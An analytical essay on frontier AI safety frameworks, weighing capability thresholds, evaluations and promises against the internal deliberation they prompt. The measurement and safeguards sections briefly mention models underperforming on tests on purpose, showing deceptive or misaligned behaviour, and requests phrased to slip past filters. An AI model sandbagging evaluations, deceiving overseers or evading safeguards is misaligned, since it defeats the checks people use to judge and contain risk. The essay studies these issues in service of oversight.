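# Should frontier AI safety frameworks be judged by their predictions or by the deliberation they force?

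## What a frontier safety framework contains and what it could be good for

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The company describes certain dangerous abilities, ideally before its models have them, and states what it will do when a model develops one. An example is helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies wrote the early ones voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

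Companies define "catastrophic" harm differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which sounds higher but has no figures attached.

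### The parts of a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has since compared the ones that companies published. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys twelve frameworks and lists the three most common dangers as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, where the worry is that new abilities could arrive faster than anyone could test for them. The frameworks differ on which other dangers they cover. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes the manipulation of people's beliefs on a large scale, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if there is a plausible path to severe harm and a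 way to measure the ability in question. The harm must also be new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

For each danger, most companies then set one or more capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability that, once reached, call for stronger safeguards or further review. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks have them, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The wording of a threshold affects which models cross it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a model that significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and also to deploy it, where the weapon has serious potential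 for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind's is a model that helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". A model that could help a student make a toxin but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold and neither of the others.

Developers need indirect evidence to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, since nobody can run the real experiment. OpenAI uses automated tests that are practical to repeat on every covered model, and it sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. It supplements these tests with "deep dives", which include expert attempts to extract dangerous help, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside parties. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. Even then,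 OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model passes a critical level before the next full assessment. To assess whether models can automate AI research, it also looks at its own rate of progress, because it thinks outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this automation than Google does.

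A company must have safeguards ready when its model crosses one of the company's thresholds. Trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limiting access to vetted customers guard against malicious users. Other safeguards are meant to stop the model from acting harmfully without being asked to. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could remove the other safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends slightly above level 2 for biological and cyber abilities, and level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. It adds that level 4 wouldn't do much good unless the whole field adopted it.

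Anthropic includes the same caveat in its policy's threshold table. One column lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the next lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second column unilaterally. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise no longer applies if Anthropic loses that lead.

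All three companies keep these decisions internal. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve its risk assessments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

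The companies also differ in what they commit to disclose. For major deployments, OpenAI has committed to releasing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it sees a need. Anthropic publishes a periodic assessment of all its deployed models and notes where it has redacted something. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public.

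### One model, from test to release

OpenAI has described its procedure in the most detail, so this example applies the steps in its *Preparedness Framework* to an invented OpenAI model, Heron, with invented scores.

Before release, staff run the automated biology tests. These cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include questions about how to fix failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI has decided beforehand that a score of 70% suggests a model may have reached High. Heron scores 78%. Staff write a Capabilities Report with the result and anything that might affect how to interpret it, then send the report to the Safety Advisory Group.

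The group can now rule that Heron has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence. It asks for a deep dive, and the company commissions a study in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without Heron. Those with the model do modestly better, but the study is small. The framework calls for a judgment on all the evidence, so neither the 78% nor the study determines the result by itself. The group decides that Heron is High.

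Work on safeguards should already be well under way, since OpenAI's policy is to start once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists each way someone could use Heron to cause severe harm, the measures against it, how well those measures performed in testing, and the remaining risk. Suppose testers have found a phrasing that sometimes gets past the filters. The advisory group can recommend release as planned, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose a narrower release, such as access for verified biologists only. After also considering what comparable models from other companies already make possible, the group recommends the narrower release. Leadership agrees, and OpenAI publishes its test results and an account of the safeguards.

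If Heron had reached "Critical", the higher level, OpenAI would have needed safeguards during development as well as before release. Under the framework, it would also have had to halt further development until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. Separately, if a rival had already released an equally capable model without comparable protection, OpenAI could have relaxed its own requirements, but only if it said so publicly, judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

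At Google DeepMind, the same model would first have reached an alert threshold, and the company would have held its release until there was a written argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic would have published an analysis of Heron's risks on release if it judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed publicly. Each process uses a number near the start, and after that people read reports and judge how much weight to give them.

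### How companies came to adopt them

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on September 19, 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, the company will have Y in place before going further. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a living document, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on May 17, 2024.

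Later that May sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to test their models for severe risks and mitigate them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on the user's own device.

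All twelve frameworks include some deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a provision for updates. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. Only seven say that the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. This omission from the other five is serious, because a test that underestimates the model makes every later step in the procedure irrelevant.

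As of December 2026, the versions in force appear to be Anthropic's 3.4, effective July 8, 2026; Google DeepMind's 3.1, dated April 17, 2026; and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. Anthropic's is its ninth in under three years, according to the policy's changelog. OpenAI's is the oldest and the least settled. It said that OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the framework would change, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity, and still referred readers to the 2025 document. OpenAI also has a separate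 Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to show how its practices line up with the law. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

### Thresholds of ability, limits on risk, and neighbouring documents

People often confuse risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might accept at most a one in ten thousand chance per year that its models contribute to an attack that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to talk a novice through growing a pathogen. Whether a model that crosses it also exceeds the risk threshold depends on how many people would try to use it for an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them, and what help they could have had elsewhere. The same ability can therefore be acceptable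 in a small trial with known customers but unacceptable in a model that anyone can download for free.

Google DeepMind explicitly separates capability thresholds from limits on risk. Reaching a critical capability level is one input to a "risk acceptance determination", in which the company also weighs the effectiveness of its safeguards, the scale of the release, the protections on rival models and past incidents. None of the three companies states a probability of catastrophe that it would accept. OpenAI puts figures on severity but requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. So nearly all the published thresholds concern capability, and a group of people decides case by case how much risk to accept.

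A framework is a company's standing policy on when staff should produce documents such as system cards, safety cases and Risk Reports, and what to do with them. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes how the company tested it and what it found. A safety case is an argument, open to assessment, that the company has reduced the severe risks tied to a model's critical abilities to an acceptable level. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models at a given date and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and must explain in it why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

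### Predicting, promising and prompting deliberation

A company with a framework is using one text for several jobs, and it can do well at some and badly at others.

A frontier safety framework makes predictions. A threshold implies that models below it add little to the danger and that models above it add a good deal unless someone intervenes. Google DeepMind comes close to saying this when it deems a model that has reached none of its levels acceptable, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. A framework also predicts which dangers will matter and whether the tests will reveal them in time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's framework as a guide to spotting progress and planning a response, written well before models approached the levels in it. Such a guide can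 prove wrong, because a model below every threshold could contribute to a disaster, or models could pass a threshold with no sign of the harm it was supposed to mark.

The company also makes promises, which it can keep or break whether or not the predictions behind them were good. These promises vary widely in strength. OpenAI has written that it will not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Anthropic publishes a list of dated safety goals alongside its policy, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments" but targets against which it will grade itself in public.

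A framework's remaining function is to make the company's own staff consider questions they might otherwise put off. Anthropic uses the term "forcing function" for a rule, target or deadline that makes people do work or face a question. It counts this effect as a past success of its policy, and hopes the Roadmap will do the same for safety work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is the company's assessment of itself, and specific examples of deliberation would support it, such as evidence that staff would not otherwise have gathered, a written objection that someone else had to answer, or a decision that changed as a result.

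In the Heron example, a framework's predictions could fail even though the deliberation it forces is useful, or the reverse. Suppose that a year after the release, biologists establish that the 70% mark meant nothing, because students with a textbook and a search engine did just as well. The prediction would have failed, but OpenAI would still have kept its promise, and the search for weaknesses may have found a hole in the filters that nobody would have looked for without the threshold. Alternatively, the mark could be exactly right and the promised safeguards in place on the day, even though staff had copied most of the Capabilities Report from the previous model's and leadership had fixed the launch date before the advisory group met. The framework would then score perfectly on its forecasts and commitments despite having led to almost no deliberation.

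The choice of standard also changes how one reads a revision. A company that changes a threshold is admitting an error if thresholds are predictions, but may be evading a commitment if they are promises. Someone who values the deliberation could take the same change as a sign that people inside the company learned something, provided there is a record of what they learned. A sceptic can answer that the documents serve none of these purposes to any serious extent, and that companies produce the reports and appoint the officers while the work goes on as before, which sociologists of law call symbolic compliance.

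A framework's predictions are easier to check than its effect on deliberation. Thresholds and commitments are public, so anyone can compare them with what happened later. Deliberation takes place in meetings and internal documents, and most of the people who can describe it work for the company that wrote the framework.

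## The case for judging frameworks by their thresholds

By the time a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, it has paid to train the model, customers are waiting, and a competitor may be weeks from releasing something similar. Everyone involved has a reason to find the risk acceptable. A limit that the company wrote a year earlier, when nobody knew which model would reach it or what a delay would cost, leaves less of the decision to them. People who judge frameworks by these limits ask whether they are set at the right level and whether the company obeys them.

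*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that sensible people will recognise danger when it arrives. It describes a rule that someone might have written in 2020, to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, or come close, and development has continued. When nobody writes a threshold down, it can shift without anyone deciding to change it. But the 2020 rule might also have stopped the industry at a point where many people now think it was right to continue.

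### The original if-then argument

The public case for such limits begins with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when METR was still called ARC Evals. METR wanted each company to state which observations would show that it was unsafe to continue, which protections it needed, and how it would catch early warnings. It also wanted each company to say whether it was prepared to pause if its protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it was doing all this.

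METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to ensure that no user could get that help and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If the developer couldn't prevent the misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent the theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing models with that ability until its security improved. For the most extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought that adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, in which case a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

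The policy was attractive because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on it. Those who expected catastrophe soon would expect the tests to halt development soon, while those who thought the worry overblown would expect the tests to find nothing and the policy to require little beyond testing. The argument depends entirely on METR's condition, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" METR also worried about tests that constantly raised false alarms, which would be no use to anyone.

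METR never expected voluntary limits to be enough. It hoped companies would try them out, outsiders would criticise them, and regulators could later adopt what worked. This was easy to miss in the original text, preserved as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, which called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. A month later, after readers worried that METR was offering a substitute for regulation, it revised the opening to say that it was not offering one.

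Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, works through one commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a tripwire: the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's example is someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the company may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that can't meet those conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once it saw signs that the tripwire was close.

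The ideal test would give such people the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Since nobody can do that, Karnofsky described some substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. A human expert can play the part of a future AI over a chat service, which would show where advice helps most. The easiest test to run, and the most common kind in 2024, is to ask the model questions about biology. Answering them is much easier than coaching someone through the real work, so a model that fails is unlikely to be much help in making a weapon, but a model that passes may or may not be. For that reason, a company can leave a buffer below the tripwire, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds.

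Karnofsky also expected the commitment to help with planning. A company that predicts when a tripwire ability will arrive can work out how many security staff it needs to hire before then. If-then commitments remain a key part of company frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A tripwire does not specify how much danger the company is willing to accept. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that companies decide this first and then derive their capability thresholds from it. They based the proposal on practice in older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per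 plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A comparable rule for AI might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

Koessler and colleagues gave several reasons for this approach. A limit on harm addresses what society cares about, whereas a capability can turn out to be harmless. It lets a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. It also leaves companies free to find better safeguards, so the rule doesn't go out of date as quickly. The reason closest to the original argument is that setting the limit first makes motivated reasoning harder. Once a company has a risk estimate for a finished model, it has a strong incentive to decide that this level of risk was acceptable all along.

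Established risk management also sets the criteria for acceptable risk first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places this step in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks, and notes that the practices emerging at AI companies often depart from established standards.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc", and that companies need to set thresholds early because some protections take a long time to build. This is plausible, but the Forum offers only reasoning and doesn't compare decisions companies made with and without thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had set their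 thresholds in an ad hoc way, with limited justification. If so, setting thresholds in advance only moves the arbitrary choice earlier. Choosing early still has some value, because a company drafting a policy doesn't yet know which of its products the choice will hurt.

To derive a threshold from a limit on harm, a company needs a model of how the harm would come about. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from each success, then compare the totals with and without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected toll is 20 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 200 deaths a year. If society would accept at most 100 more, the capability threshold belongs at the level of help that raises the chance of success to 0.15%. But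 if only two groups a year are trying, a model could raise the chance to 0.6% within the same limit. The right threshold depends heavily on how many people want to carry out such an attack, and an AI company is in a poor position to know that.

Anterola and colleagues tried to do this with real data, and their results differed by field. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range was $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they used illustrative guesses for the chances of success. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number.

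Koessler and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. There is little data from past incidents, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. They also warned that a limit on risk gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates, an objection that has since become central to the case for judging frameworks by deliberation. Copying a limit from another industry would not solve the problem, because official limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They advised using limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Neither should determine a decision by itself until the risk estimates improve.

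Companies have made only a start on this. At the 2024 Seoul summit, they promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. It received partial credit for defining severe harm, but lost marks because it does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to that definition. California and New York have set a much lower level of severity in law. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, the two states' laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

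The missing connection affects what a company can claim when its model stays below every threshold. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that to show a model is safe, a company must show that it followed its framework and also explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy. As an illustration, they sketch a safety case that limits the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. A company that set this limit would have to show that a model just under its biology threshold meets it, which is much harder than showing that the model scored 69% on a test with a threshold of 70%.

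### Six predictions inside one threshold

Karnofsky's tripwire looks like a single rule, but it works as intended only if six separate predictions are correct:

1. Testers can measure whether a model has the ability.
2. A model with the ability is much more dangerous than one without it.
3. The company will notice the ability before the model can do harm.
4. The safeguards that the policy names are enough.
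5. The company can build those safeguards in time.
6. The company will do what it wrote.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examined the problem of measurement in most detail. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Testers use proxy tasks, and a model's failure on a proxy is reassuring only if anyone able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. A model might fail a test on repairing a botched laboratory procedure and still help an attacker who has found a simpler procedure. A test can also understate a model's ability if the model underperforms on purpose, or if someone later finds a better technique for prompting or further training it. Karnofsky pointed out that a test can overstate ability too, when a model passes because it has memorised similar questions.

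Barnett and Thiergart thought these assumptions might be justifiable for human misuse. Testers can have better access than attackers, including a version of the model without safety training, so they have a fair chance of finding whatever an attacker would find. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts harmfully on its own, because it might cause harm in a way no human would think to test.

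How much danger a new ability adds depends partly on conditions outside the company. Koessler and colleagues criticised companies for asking whether an ability could lead to disaster without asking how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Karnofsky gave the example of biological weapons. If governments had tight enough controls on the materials, such as made-to-order DNA, even expert advice might not help an attacker much, and the same model would then pose much less danger.

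Whether a company notices a dangerous ability in time depends on how abilities develop. Many safety arguments assume that testers will see a milder, precursor ability first, as Barnett and Thiergart explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They accept that some abilities come in a predictable order, since a model will probably write simple programs before complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But they found no general method for predicting the order, or how much additional training separates the precursor from the dangerous ability. If both arrive in the same training run, a company can follow its testing schedule and still have no warning.

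The predictions about safeguards are uncertain for similar reasons. When Karnofsky wrote, people could get past the refusals of nearly any language model by phrasing a request the right way, and nobody knew when or whether that would change. Karnofsky's standard for success was that a skilled team tries to break the protections and fails. Such a failure is good evidence about that team's methods but weaker evidence about everyone else's. A threshold is also a forecast that the safeguards will be ready before the ability is, and the company has to make it when it may have built neither.

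*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on eight promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards, based on their public disclosures. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight, while eleven companies scored zero on one of them. A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without telling anyone, and nobody had set up a way to find out which. Those promises were vaguer than most safety frameworks, so the scores are at best weak evidence of how a company would treat a specific threshold. They also show how hard it is for outsiders to confirm that a company kept a promise when it has no duty to report.

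If each of the six predictions had a 90% chance of being right, and they were independent, all six would hold about 53% of the time. The 90% is invented, and the predictions aren't independent, because a company that tests carelessly is also more likely to miss a deadline. Still, the calculation shows why someone can find every step plausible and doubt the whole. Some failures are also worse than others. A company that overestimates the danger of an ability wastes money and annoys some customers, but a company whose safeguards are too weak exposes people to a danger it thinks it has dealt with.

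### How much an alarm proves

Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms. Take a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and a test that flags 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. It flags 90 dangerous models and 270 safe ones, so only 25% of the 360 flagged models are dangerous. Of the 640 models it doesn't flag, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.6%.

The test is useful because it separates models that each had a 10% chance of being dangerous into one group at 25% and another at 1.6%. A company could reasonably act on this difference. At 25%, a safeguard that would fully prevent the harm is worth having if the harm would cost more than four times as much as the safeguard, as a potential catastrophe would. A critic could still truthfully say that three out of four alarms are false.

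People also disagree about how many models are dangerous to begin with, and the same test result leaves them with very different conclusions:

| Share of models believed to be dangerous before testing | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |

Someone who starts at 1% still thinks the model is almost certainly safe after the test flags it, while someone who starts at 50% would be worried even if the test hadn't flagged it. This weakens the hope that optimists and pessimists could sign the same policy and use test results to settle their disagreement, because a test with these error rates is not accurate enough to outweigh what each side already believed.

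An alarm may therefore persuade nobody outside the company. Staff can look at the test, try the model themselves and take precautions at moderate cost. Halting a whole industry would cost far more, so a government considering it needs stronger evidence. Competitors have good reason to assume that alarms about their own models are false. Outsiders often can't examine the test either, because companies rely heavily on internal, proprietary ones, as Anterola and colleagues note. A company that stopped at its threshold could be the only one to do so, and would have a 25% chance of having been right.

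Better testing would help. If the false alarm rate fell from 30% to 10%, half of flagged models would be dangerous. Adding a second test with the original error rates would achieve the same figure among models flagged by both, provided that the two tests' errors were unrelated. Two sets of biology questions probably wouldn't meet that condition, because a model that had memorised a textbook could score misleadingly well on both. Laboratory studies with volunteers produce different kinds of errors, so they add more information, but they are slow and expensive.

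The company can also make the test more sensitive, which is what a buffer does. Suppose it now flags 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. The chance that an unflagged model is dangerous drops from 1.6% to about 0.3%, but the chance that a flagged one is dangerous also drops, from 25% to about 15%, so its alarms become even less convincing. A threshold that triggers modest precautions should probably be set this way. A threshold meant to justify stopping development, or to convince governments that everyone should stop, needs far fewer false alarms.

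### Limits that a company can drop

Even a company that overcame all these problems and put its threshold in exactly the right place would still have to obey the limit, and some critics think a limit the company can remove protects nobody. They argued this most forcefully after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had described that pledge as perhaps the most notable part of its own policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an earlier statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

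The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concluded that Anthropic now had only statements of intent, and that outsiders could either trust its leadership to choose well or not. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that nobody can experiment with different firm commitments to see which work best, because a commitment that is open to experiment isn't firm. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. Still, Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz noted that hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would.

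The reply is that no voluntary policy was ever irrevocable, and that the people who designed these policies had said so. METR's original post suggested a clause that would let a company continue development if other developers' work posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted the alternatives. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky recommended "escape clauses" for the same situation. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy had such a clause, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

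These clauses allowed exceptions, but they don't settle what people had reason to believe. The exceptions were for a company responding to someone else's recklessness, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now prepared to reach a threshold first. Habryka also recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and thinks the new policy is better, conceded part of this. Thomas wrote that no version of the policy had made clear what a "commitment" was, but that its early text and many employees' statements gave a more ironclad impression than was justified, which showed poor judgement.

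The critics are right about the cases that matter most, though "protects nobody" goes too far. A promise can constrain a company without being irrevocable, as long as breaking it has consequences. For a voluntary framework, the consequences are mostly that people get angry and trust the company less. Mowshowitz describes this anger as the enforcement mechanism. It may well be enough to make a company run its tests, publish the results and put up with some inconvenient filters. It is much less likely to work when keeping the promise would mean giving up a leading position in the industry, which is the situation companies were supposed to write limits for in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a pattern in which AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive, then go back on it once "the bill comes due". He could recall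 only one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. By Yudkowsky's account, Google then broke its promises about the board. This is one hostile observer's memory and not a count, but it is consistent with the companies' incentives.

This leads many supporters of thresholds to want them in law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each company can slow only itself, so one that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and such spending pays off only if development continues quickly. A legal limit would also apply to competitors, which removes the best excuse for breaking it. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and require developers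 to publish the assumptions behind their tests for outside experts to review. Development would have to stop if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions. They acknowledge that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, so strict enforcement might halt frontier development immediately.

A law can also lock in a bad threshold. Buhl and colleagues caution that highly specific commitments may not suit future systems, because people understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. Thomas counts this in favour of having started with voluntary policies, because companies learned that it was extremely hard to specify precise thresholds years ahead before any government had written those thresholds into law. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators set the acceptable level of risk and leave companies to work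 out which abilities and safeguards keep them within it. The legal limit could then stay the same while the technology changed, but regulators would have to check each company's estimate of the risk, and nobody can yet make those estimates reliably.

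## The case for judging frameworks by the deliberation they force

Holden Karnofsky, an early designer of if-then commitments, led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the best-known such commitment. He had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on the policy, and began pushing for the change a month later. He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders. When Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, Karnofsky published a long essay in a personal capacity, arguing that a framework can be worth having even if nobody can rely on it to stop the company.

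Karnofsky writes that the first aim in 2023 was to get companies working urgently on safeguards, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. A company that has said publicly that it needs a certain protection will be embarrassed to fall short, so it will try hard to build it. For this to work, the protection has to be worth building, but the promise doesn't have to be unbreakable and the threshold doesn't have to be exactly right.

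Karnofsky also wants policies to remove as much risk as possible for each unit of "business pain". He says this is for the sake of safety, because demands that look unreasonable tend to backfire. Staff who think a requirement is pointless will do only what it literally requires. The people who care most about safety end up doing compliance instead of more important work, and everyone else starts to resent safety measures in general. A good firm commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing, but a bad one makes it harder to do the right thing, and Karnofsky now thinks good ones are harder to write than he once believed.

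### Anthropic's theory of change

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) described what it had hoped for from the policy in 2023. It had hoped that the policy would make its staff treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and that other companies would adopt similar policies, which might inform legislation. It had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade the rest of the industry and governments to act. Finally, it had hoped that governments would be helping by the time models needed protections that no company could build alone, such as defences against the best-resourced states.

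Anthropic thinks the pressure on its own staff worked. They built better filters for dangerous requests, and it proved feasible to put in place the safeguards Anthropic calls ASL-3, which are mainly meant to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. It also thinks its example influenced others, since other companies soon adopted similar frameworks and governments later began to require them.

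Thresholds worked poorly as a way to persuade people. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Slower studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, the US federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

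If Anthropic is right about this, it is a good reason to judge frameworks by their effect inside the company. Engineers will build a filter to meet a threshold they accept, even if the threshold is slightly wrong, but one meant to persuade a rival or a government has to be accurate enough to survive hostile scrutiny. However, Anthropic is assessing its own work, and it can't know how much credit it deserves for other companies' frameworks, since METR was urging all of them to write one.

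### How a public goal changes what people do

Karnofsky uses jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's protections, to explain the mechanism. Resisting them takes work from many departments. Engineers have to build filters into the production systems and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests are blocked and decide who gets an exemption. Partner companies that serve the model have to run the same filters. Most of these people are busy with other work and have their own opinions about what is dangerous. Left to themselves, some wouldn't do their part, and attackers would use the gaps.

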